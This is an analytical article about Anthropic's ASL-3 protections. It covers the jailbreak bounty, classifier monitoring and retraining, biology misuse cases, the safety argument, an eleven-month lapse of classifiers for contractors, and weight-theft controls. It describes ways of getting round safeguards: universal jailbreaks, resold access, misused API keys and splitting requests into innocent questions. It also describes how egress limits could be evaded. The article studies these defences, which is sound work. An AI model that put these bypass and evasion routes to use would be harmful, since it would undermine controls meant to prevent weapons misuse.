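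Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered rewards of up to $15,000 in 2024, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000. Anthropic had said it might raise payments if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more than the bounty or if too few people took part, but the later page doesn't explain the increase.

Testers now get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest, most advanced model with its current classifiers. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from publishing jailbreaks, even repaired ones, without permission. This keeps working attacks away from people who might reuse them, but outsiders depend on Anthropic to learn how many jailbreaks the programme finds, and the programme's page does not give a number.

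Anthropic also monitors ordinary use automatically. Its real-time classifiers must run as fast as Claude writes, which limits their size. Its offline classifiers check conversations afterwards, so they can be more powerful. They run too late to block an answer, but they can detect jailbreaks in use and help Anthropic measure how often new ones appear.

Anthropic planned to check these monitors on traffic from its bounty testers, who it knows are trying to get past the defences. If a tester reports a successful jailbreak that the monitors did not flag, Anthropic has found a gap in the monitoring too. Its safeguards report doesn't include a detection rate, so it is hard to judge what share of real jailbreaks the monitors would catch.

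Some attackers may share a jailbreak without telling Anthropic, so the company pays outside threat intelligence firms to search public sources and black markets for universal jailbreaks that could be used for weapons work. The firms also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that give software access to Claude. A key from an organisation exempt from the screening would be especially valuable. Anthropic also uses black-market prices to check whether its bounty is high enough, since a tester who could sell a jailbreak for much more than $26,000 would have less reason to report it.

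Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* still listed bug bounties, searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, and repairs among the protections for ASL-3 models.

### How Anthropic repairs a bypass

The quickest repair is to retrain a classifier on the new attack. A few examples are not enough, so Anthropic uses a technique called jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates many variations of a reported jailbreak for other harmful requests. The developers then train the classifier on these variations along with harmless prompts, so that it does not block more harmless requests.

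Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of attack and three language models. With one observed example of each kind, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. Attackers can also modify a jailbreak after a repair, so the researchers tested variants the classifier had not seen, and the success rate of those fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the benefit came from the generated examples. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12% when the researchers only repeated the original examples, and about 1.3% when they generated up to 1,000 variations for each kind of attack.

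Anthropic then tried the technique on about 16,000 prompts from the invited study of its prototype. It split them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the data by date makes the test more realistic, because a developer has to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But all the prompts came from one study, and many of the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones. A new kind of attack could be harder to block. Anthropic expects that some attacks will get around retrained classifiers and require a different defence.

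Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could then take days. Retraining also made the classifier block somewhat more legitimate biology content, so a faster release is not always better. Anthropic's plan allows 1 to 10 days for most repairs of this kind. How quickly Anthropic acts depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, and how much the repair would burden the company and its legitimate users.

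These times start when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak. If an attacker keeps one secret for a month, a repair that takes three hours to prepare doesn't help during that month. The speed of the whole process therefore depends at least as much on the bounty and the monitoring as on the retraining.

Anthropic allows weeks or months to design new defences for weaknesses that retraining cannot fix. One option it listed in May 2025 was classifiers that work on the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues later developed one such defence, the linear probe.

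### The biology cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, found through this monitoring, in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. The accounts belonged to scientists or to services that resold access to scientists, and the cases involved users in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The classifiers had blocked only some of the work, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified.

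| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Blocked the requests tied to a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Did not block a grant application |
| Designing new molecules from animal venoms | Let most of it through |
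| Redesigning several toxins | Let most of it through |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to give chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, more dangerous properties. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifiers had blocked every exchange about the application.

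Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that gave the platform access, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to other companies' models with weaker safeguards, while Claude continued to help edit the results of the chikungunya research.

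In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of this work took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block it. Anthropic took this as evidence that the safeguards had worked, since they limited the researcher to models that could give much less help. Anthropic described the help as mainly clerical, though it included ideas for studies and their design. The case also shows that a scientist could use Claude Sonnet 4, which has weaker protections, extensively for research on a potential pandemic virus.

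The other three cases mostly fell outside the classifiers' purpose. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop beginners from making known weapons, but these cases involved trained scientists working on new compounds or on research with a plausible medical purpose. In the smallpox-related case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

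Anthropic could not establish what any of these people intended, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could put them in danger. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and a capable attacker would describe it as medical research. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

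In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The secrecy could be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential. Anthropic banned the accounts in both the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, a violation it could establish without knowing the users' intentions.

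Some headlines overstated the evidence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* called the biology cases perhaps the most worrying in the report. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* noted, however, that Anthropic had not accused the scientists of intending harm. Anthropic concluded that state-linked scientists were routinely evading its access controls, but did not claim that an attack was imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

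These users mostly got around Anthropic's controls by hiding their location, buying access from resellers or using weaker models, rather than by defeating its classifiers. A bounty for universal jailbreaks would not uncover these methods, and retraining a classifier on the users' messages would risk blocking medical research. Anthropic concluded that it needed to know more about who its users were, keep enough data to investigate them, and offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

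## Anthropic's argument that the safeguards suffice

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 expecting that people would sometimes get past its safeguards, so it had to argue that the safeguards were still good enough. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets seven criteria for this: threat modelling, layered defences, red-teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, controls on trusted users, and protection in partners' environments, where another company runs the model. Anthropic did not publish the details of its threat models or any of its case on partners' environments, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

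### How Anthropic read its own standard

The policy doesn't define how robust a model has to be. Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 Deployment Standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals get and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths.

Anthropic set no numerical target because, it said, nobody has yet established that AI helps people make such weapons, so there are no real-world statistics for calculating the probability of a catastrophe. It also said that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that it understood the standard as a promise to end that situation.

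Anthropic considered and rejected two stricter readings of its policy. One would require it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely paths that are much harder to block. The other would require its safeguards to be 100% effective against the threats it had identified. The policy never states such a strict requirement, and its provisions on monitoring and rapid repair would make little sense if it required defences never to fail. The policy also describes good risk management as "proportional" and "iterative", and Anthropic argued that the drawbacks of extremely restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits and that such measures could hold back its other work on reducing risk.

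These are good reasons not to demand a perfect defence, but one of the policy's own criteria sets a standard between that and a significant obstacle. Anthropic's red-teaming has to demonstrate that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. An obstacle can be significant without making success highly unlikely. Anthropic cited its red-teaming results under this criterion, but it based its overall argument on the weaker standard of a significant obstacle.

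A numerical target was also more feasible than Anthropic's reasoning suggests. Although nobody can measure the probability of a biological attack with Claude's help, a company can measure how many hours a skilled tester needs to find a jailbreak, or how many days a year a public jailbreak works. Anthropic estimated the number of days, but as an expectation rather than a limit it had to meet.

### The argument in steps

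Anthropic's case amounts to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The main danger is a person without expertise who uses Claude to develop a weapon of the kind the classifiers cover.
2. Such a person needs substantial guidance over weeks or months, with dozens of questions.
3. To get that guidance from a guarded model, the person needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct, an exemption from the screening, a copy of the weights, or a way to learn enough from harmless-looking questions.
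4. Universal jailbreaks of that quality are hard to find, and Anthropic can notice and repair them quickly.
5. The other routes are unlikely to work.

Conclusion: the safeguards put significant obstacles in the likeliest paths to harm, and so they meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

The argument also needs a sixth premise, that the safeguards are running wherever people can use the model. Anthropic came closest to stating this premise in a footnote. If its output classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions, Anthropic would treat the period as somewhat like one in which a universal jailbreak was available, though worse. It expected such failures to be rare.

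### Seven ways to get help from the model

Anthropic went through seven variants of the threat. They fall into four groups, according to what the attacker relies on.

| The attacker relies on | Variants | Why Anthropic considered the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1. Uses a publicly known one<br>2. Finds one alone<br>3. Gets a secret one from someone else | Jailbreaks are hard to find, and others would probably find them too, which would lead to a repair |
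| Trusted access | 4. Obtains an exemption or exploits someone else's | Vetting, security requirements and monitoring |
| Stolen weights | 5. Steals them for private use<br>6. Uses a copy that a thief has made widely available | Security controls, and a good chance of noticing a widely available copy |
| Harmless-looking questions | 7. Learns enough from seemingly benign topics | The classifiers are designed to block this |

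Anthropic gave most weight to the first variant, because it would be the easy method if there were no classifiers. Anthropic defines a publicly known jailbreak as one that an ordinary internet search turns up. Besides its test results, it offered two reasons why such jailbreaks should be rare. First, fixes for one kind of attack also help against others, so the system should get stronger over time. Second, few people have a motive to look for jailbreaks, since the classifiers block only a small number of uses and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. The second reason has probably weakened, because by 2026 Anthropic's screening covered far more subjects and therefore hindered more people.

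For the second and third variants, Anthropic argues that an attacker would need to have a private jailbreak well before bounty testers or anyone else found it. This argument holds if people searching separately tend to find the same weaknesses. If there are many different weaknesses, testers could report dozens without finding the attacker's. Retraining on variations of known attacks should block secret jailbreaks that closely resemble them, but an unusual one could survive for a long time. Buying a jailbreak is harder still, because the seller must deal only with people who won't report it for the bounty, and the buyer risks exposure.

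The seventh variant has the weakest support. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop such attempts, but that isn't evidence that they do, and some of the dual-use research Anthropic described in September 2026 got past them. Trained scientists were behind those cases, however. A better defence than the one Anthropic gave is that a beginner would find it much harder to divide a weapons project into innocent questions, because doing so requires knowing which questions to ask.

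### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". That is about 36 to 73 days a year, or fewer.

Anthropic published no calculation behind this estimate. If jailbreaks don't overlap, the number of days a year when a public jailbreak works is the number of new ones multiplied by how many days each lasts. The estimate therefore allows for about four to seven new public jailbreaks a year if each lasts ten days from publication to repair, or about 12 to 24 if each lasts three days. Intensive testing had found only a few effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic planned to complete most classifier repairs within ten days, so the estimate was plausible as long as the company learned of new jailbreaks quickly.

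That last point is open to some doubt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods. It is good that the institute reports them, but its success suggests that the bounty programme and the other searches miss many.

If jailbreaks work on only one day in five to ten, the protection this gives depends on how much help an attacker needs. An attacker who needed 30 days of advice would get it in about 150 days at the higher rate and about 300 at the lower. Both fit within the year that Anthropic's policy assumes attackers have. The attacker would have to find each new jailbreak, accept worse answers, and sometimes wait for weeks in the middle of an experiment. These obstacles would hinder a beginner, but a patient one could still finish.

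An attacker who needs only one day of good advice has a much easier task. If each day independently had a one in ten chance of offering a working jailbreak, the chance of at least one such day within a month would be about 96%. In practice these days would cluster, because a jailbreak usually works for several days in a row, so the wait could be longer. But the attacker would very probably get a chance within a year.

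### What the 24-person trial adds

Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. Its most direct evidence is the 24-person planning trial, in which people using a known jailbreak did no better than those with the internet alone and significantly worse than those with a model without safeguards.

Each person was to spend up to 16 hours on the plan. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience scored the plans using a rubric written in advance. Anthropic had predicted that if the jailbreak failed to bring out the key scientific and strategic details, its users would do noticeably worse than the unguarded group, and the results matched this prediction.

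With eight people in each group, though, a conventional statistical test would detect a difference of one standard deviation less than half the time. The lack of a significant difference between the jailbreak and internet groups is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreak gave no help.

The time limits were also unequal. The jailbreak group had an extra day, which may have been more than, less than, or equal to the time it lost to technical problems. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get virology answers with the tool and helped those who reported errors.

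Participants received the jailbreak as a finished tool. Someone who understood how it worked might have adapted it and got better answers. Anthropic called the results preliminary and warned against generalising from them. The results support the claim that a jailbreak can succeed but still be of little use, though they don't show how often that happens.

### How much rests on sustained guidance

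The estimate of one day in five to ten is reassuring mainly because of the second premise, that a beginner needs help over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledged that this premise might be wrong, because someone might use the model briefly to draw up a very good plan and then carry it out over a longer period without further help. It wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this was.

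Anthropic provisionally left threats that depend on a single short exchange out of its main analysis. It reasoned that anyone with weeks or months to spend on a weapon would be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice. Anthropic believed that its safeguards would still reduce the risk significantly if this assumption were wrong, because the classifiers also try to block short requests, but it said this was harder to be sure of.

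In Anthropic's own trials, people with an unguarded model wrote much better plans than the control group within two days, so even brief access gives some benefit. But every plan in the Claude Opus 4 trial contained at least one critical failure, and whoever wrote such a plan would need to come back for more help once it went wrong.

The 2025 laboratory trial also gives mixed evidence. Many novices in the DNA assembly task chose the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and a few good answers at the start could have corrected that. But most of those who chose both correctly still failed at the lab work, where they would have needed help with problems as they arose.

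thezvi accepts that sustained use is probably more dangerous, but argues that a single exchange could also help a great deal. An attacker may be stuck at only one or a few points, and one answer could remove the obstacle. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report still played down short exchanges, partly because the models have poor strategic judgement. Thezvi objects that the attacker may be missing a particular fact or technique rather than a strategy.

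This objection is strongest when the attacker already has some training. A beginner is likely to get stuck many times and cannot know in advance where. But the assumption that attackers will need repeated help becomes less reliable as models improve, because the fewer critical errors there are in a plan that a model produces in one day, the less an attacker needs to ask later.

### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

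The sixth premise, that the safeguards are running wherever people can use the model, is the one that failed in practice. Anthropic disclosed in its second *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, that the biological classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the lapse involved roughly 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

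The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so nothing reached a reviewer. Constantin explains that finding this traffic afterwards required going back to the raw transcripts. The policy calls for layers of defence, each able to catch what gets past the one before, but this one setting disabled two of them.

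The gap opened when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so it probably affected Claude Opus 4 from the start, and later ASL-3 models too. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the affected models. But Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, two months after the gap closed, although contractors may have worked with early versions.

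Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet contractors. Many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to a passage of the report that Constantin quotes. CB-1 covers known types of weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic accepted that before April 2026 a CB-1 threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

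The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and the average was about 2,700 exchanges per person. Anyone who got such a job could therefore have received the sustained guidance that Anthropic considers hard to obtain, without needing a jailbreak that beat the classifiers. Claude's refusal training presumably still applied in most cases, but Anthropic says jailbreaks that defeat it are widely available.

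### What Anthropic looked for and found

Anthropic discovered the gap in April 2026, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It then had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had written on the platforms during those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises and 62 did not.

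Staff read the 62 transcripts and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming. Clubic reports that they found no clearly concerning malicious use, only a handful of conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

This is fairly good evidence that misuse was not widespread. It is weaker evidence that there was no single careful attacker, because Anthropic considered a red-teaming job a likely way for an attacker to gain access. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job, and Anthropic read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If those 30 were a random sample and all were harmless, close to a tenth of the 378 could still have been malicious. The review also depended on Claude Sonnet 5 recognising disguised requests.

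The models that contractors used for most of this time were also weaker than today's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic later concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. That lowers the likely harm somewhat, but ASL-3 was a precaution against help for beginners, who have more to gain from a model than experts do.

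### The promise to check across surfaces

Anthropic had promised in May 2025 to watch for this kind of failure. It would keep an inventory of its models across surfaces, the ways people reach them, and assess whether the classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards still worked on each. It would also keep testing for consistency "across product surfaces" and reassess the whole argument at least once a year. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days.

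The Deployment Standard applies to Anthropic's own employees as well as its customers, so there is no good reason to leave out 50,000 contractors. Anthropic could still say that a feedback platform is not a product, and on a narrow reading the promised tests would not have covered it. The 30-day rule could not help while nobody knew about the problem. The iXBT article reports that the February 2026 risk report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk, which suggests that the company had left them off its list rather than tested them and missed the fault.

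In that February report, with the gap still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it changed the rating to low but not negligible and applied its lower confidence to February as well. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". thezvi points out that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition, so the change shows that Anthropic became less confident but not by how much.

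Another failure in April 2026 followed a similar pattern of slow discovery and quick repair. Workers at a data-labelling contractor exploited a flaw to get an API key for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. They had access for several weeks, and for two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Clubic reports that the company learned about it from an outside tip.

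Few outsiders have examined this part of the argument. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's section on models that act against their developers' intentions, not its section on biological weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it had not.

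Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar undiscovered problems exist. thezvi agrees that this matters more than the contractor traffic, and suspects that someone who claims to have bypassed the classifiers may well have found a place where they were not running.

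## Protecting the model weights from theft

Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only while Claude runs on systems that Anthropic or its partners control, so they would not cover a stolen copy run elsewhere. Anthropic could switch its classifiers on when it found that they had not been running for contractors, but it could not do that for a stolen copy. The copy would still have Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, which is part of the weights, but Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that fine-tuning would probably make such safeguards easy to remove.

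Someone with a stolen copy of the model could question it for months without Anthropic's safeguards, which is the sustained help that Anthropic most wants to prevent. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, but it cannot repair or recall a stolen copy. If the thief published the copy, anyone with suitable hardware could run it, and later advances in fine-tuning could make it more useful.

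### Which attackers the standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then lists who counts.

| Attacker | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
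| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| Employees working under a state's influence | No |
| State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No |

Anthropic leaves the strongest attackers out of ASL-3's scope on the grounds that the model would add little to what they can already do. This makes sense for a state that wants the model for its weapons programme. It makes less sense for a state that steals the model for its commercial value and then loses control of the copy, because the weights could reach the people ASL-3 is meant to stop.

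### Controls for each stage of an attack

Anthropic divides the theft of model weights into three stages. First, the attacker gets in through an employee's device, a supplier's software, an office or a cloud server. The attacker then reaches more sensitive systems and finally moves the weights out. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls against these attacks and describes four in some detail.

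Two of them mainly address the first stage. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff devices (binary allowlisting) and uses software that detects intrusions. Together, these block what Anthropic calls "less sophisticated malware", but they give less protection against someone who steals a password and then uses approved programs.

The second control protects the code that Anthropic relies on. An attacker who can't break into a system directly may still be able to hide a weakness in its software. In the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, every change must carry a cryptographic signature showing who made it, and some changes need extra reviews. Named teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks don't slow its engineers much.

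Two-party control addresses the second stage. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights without a second person's approval. The control is weaker if two employees work together, or if approvers get used to agreeing without asking questions.

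The fourth control addresses the last stage by limiting egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic considered the other three controls established good practice at security-conscious organisations, but described this one as more unusual and experimental.

### How a speed limit helps to catch a thief

Egress limits work because model weights are very large. The time needed to steal them is their size divided by the outbound transfer rate.

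As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. Copying them out at 100 megabytes a second would take 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

If Anthropic's security staff took a day to notice a transfer, the first thief would have finished about 21 hours earlier. The second would have copied about 86 gigabytes, less than 9% of the file, and staff could block the rest. An incomplete copy would probably be of little use.

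A thief could shorten the delay by storing each number in the weights less precisely. This might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the slower transfer would then take 2.9 days. A thief could also send pieces out by several routes, so the limit has to apply to all of them together. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Still, a delay of three days leaves much more time for an alarm to work than a delay of three hours.

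Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and did not disclose the limits or the size of the weights. It expected to lower the limits "over time" until undetected theft became very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low when it released Claude Opus 4. To set any limit, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its systems, and it reported that this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

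### Monitoring, staffing and audits

The speed limit only helps if someone notices the theft. Anthropic collects security records in one place, analyses them automatically and raises alerts about unusual activity. It also sets traps for intruders, known as honeypots. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 included using fake model weights as honeypots. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so any attempt to do so is a strong warning. The plans also included tools that let researchers work without direct access to the weights, regular sweeps of offices for listening devices, and simulated attacks by insiders.

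In its policy, Anthropic expected a company meeting the standard to have roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work. It reported 5.2%, just inside that range. The figure measures effort, but a small skilled team may protect a company better than a large one.

Anthropic also had to plan audits of its security design and of how well it worked in practice, including tests by well-known experts hired to attack its systems. Outside auditors had already reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions", which Anthropic did not publish. The company also held several general security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These show that auditors checked its security management and controls against recognised standards, but not that a criminal group would fail to steal the weights.

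Anthropic's plans for further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so it knew that some of the controls had gaps at launch. Such gaps are common in large companies, but a thief needs only one useful exception, and outsiders can't tell how serious these were.

Anthropic does not run Claude only on its own systems, so its cloud partners have duties too. They must have equivalent protections, including:

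- multi-factor authentication, access based on each person's role, and approval for access to deployed models;
- code review by more than one person, and checks that nobody has tampered with the software;
- separation of Claude from other customers' systems;
- records of who did what, protection against the partner's own insiders, and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in.

### The amendment eight days before launch

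Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The version of the policy that took effect that day excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". The second term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access.

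The new text no longer covers an engineer who can request temporary access and decides to steal the weights for money. The old text did, because no state was involved. How much this change matters depends on how many people can request such access, and Anthropic did not give a number.

Two thresholds call for ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For the threshold on automating AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

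The first reason is only partly convincing. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but any one of them could publish the weights and give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic could repair a jailbreak, but it could not take back published weights. The second reason leaves out the risk of a hostile or less careful developer stealing a model that can automate research and using it to speed up its own work.

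Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its policy updates page. In the comments on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements, and the post's author replied that this was the more significant walkback. Critics suspected that Anthropic had weakened the requirements at the last minute because it could not meet the old ones.

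Anthropic had an incentive to do so, because without the required security it would have had to either adopt an equally strong stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else, or delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 until its security was ready.

The timing fits the critics' explanation but does not prove it. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too inconvenient to keep. It may also have examined the wording closely only because it was about to apply the standard for the first time. Anthropic explained why it thought the new scope was sufficient, but it appears never to have said publicly whether it could have met the old standard on launch day.

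Critics also pointed out that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop an employee with access from stealing the weights may not be able to stop a criminal group that controls that employee's laptop. Two-party control partly answers this objection, because both the employee and the hacker would need someone else's approval. Attackers outside the standard's scope therefore still face obstacles, although Anthropic does not claim that these would stop them. At launch, Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders.

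### Comparison with RAND's security levels

Under the policy, Anthropic should follow existing guidance where appropriate, including *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop. The comparison in the last column of the table is approximate because RAND and Anthropic describe attackers differently.

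| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Nearest Anthropic standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Below ASL-2 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | ASL-2 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | ASL-3, except for insiders with access |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers | Above ASL-3 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Above ASL-3 |

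Before the amendment, ASL-3 was close to RAND's third security level. The amended standard covers the outside attackers at that level but only some of the insiders, and it excludes the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

ASL-3 was not meant to reach the two highest levels, and probably no company could have reached the top one. In its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers was not currently possible.

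### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The amendment caused a second dispute in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that an AI company's weights are no more secure than the data centres that hold them. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude, and Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, that company's espionage team could get physical access to machines running Claude.

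Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. But the standard covers espionage teams even if they are unlikely to try, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. When Habryka asked whether this included protection from the providers' own executives, Clinton said the May amendment addressed this concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access.

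The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees" and covers partners' environments under a separate heading. Karnofsky's reading is closer to a common use of "insider" in security, but few readers would guess from the text that a Google executive could count as an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky later wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he was not sure why the policy refers to systems that process weights. He promised to push for clearer wording or a revision in the next version.

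Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka, who like others had expected 50 to 100 people, estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

The practical danger depends on the hardware as well as the definition. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps in that protection. Habryka replied that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access to a typical machine could still extract the weights. Neither side could show how well the machines running Claude would resist such an attack.

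Karnofsky gave a better defence of the standard than the argument about definitions. At this level of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. A cloud company that stole Claude to improve its own models would have a strong reason to keep the copy secret. But if that was Anthropic's view, the policy did not need to promise protection against corporate espionage.

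### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can read the standard, compare its versions and confirm that Anthropic holds its certifications. They have to take the company's word for almost everything else, including the number of controls, the share of staff in security and how well the egress limits work.

The policy gives Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust the full report on the safeguards, and gives employees a summary. Employees may be the best check, because they can consider how easily they could take the weights themselves. Critics of the amendment worried that it had weakened this check. An engineer who sees how to steal the weights and can request access to them can no longer cite this as evidence that Anthropic has failed to meet its standard.

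Anthropic has good reason to keep many details secret. For example, a thief who knew the exact limit on transfer speed could stay just below it. But an independent auditor could confirm that copying out the weights would take much longer than Anthropic normally needs to detect a transfer, without publishing either figure. That would be far more informative than a count of controls or a general certificate.

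### Evidence from 2026

There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing Claude's weights. This is only weak evidence that they haven't been stolen, since a careful thief would try to leave no trace and might keep the copy private. The contractors who obtained an API key in April 2026 could use Anthropic's models but did not get the weights, so Anthropic was able to cut off their access.

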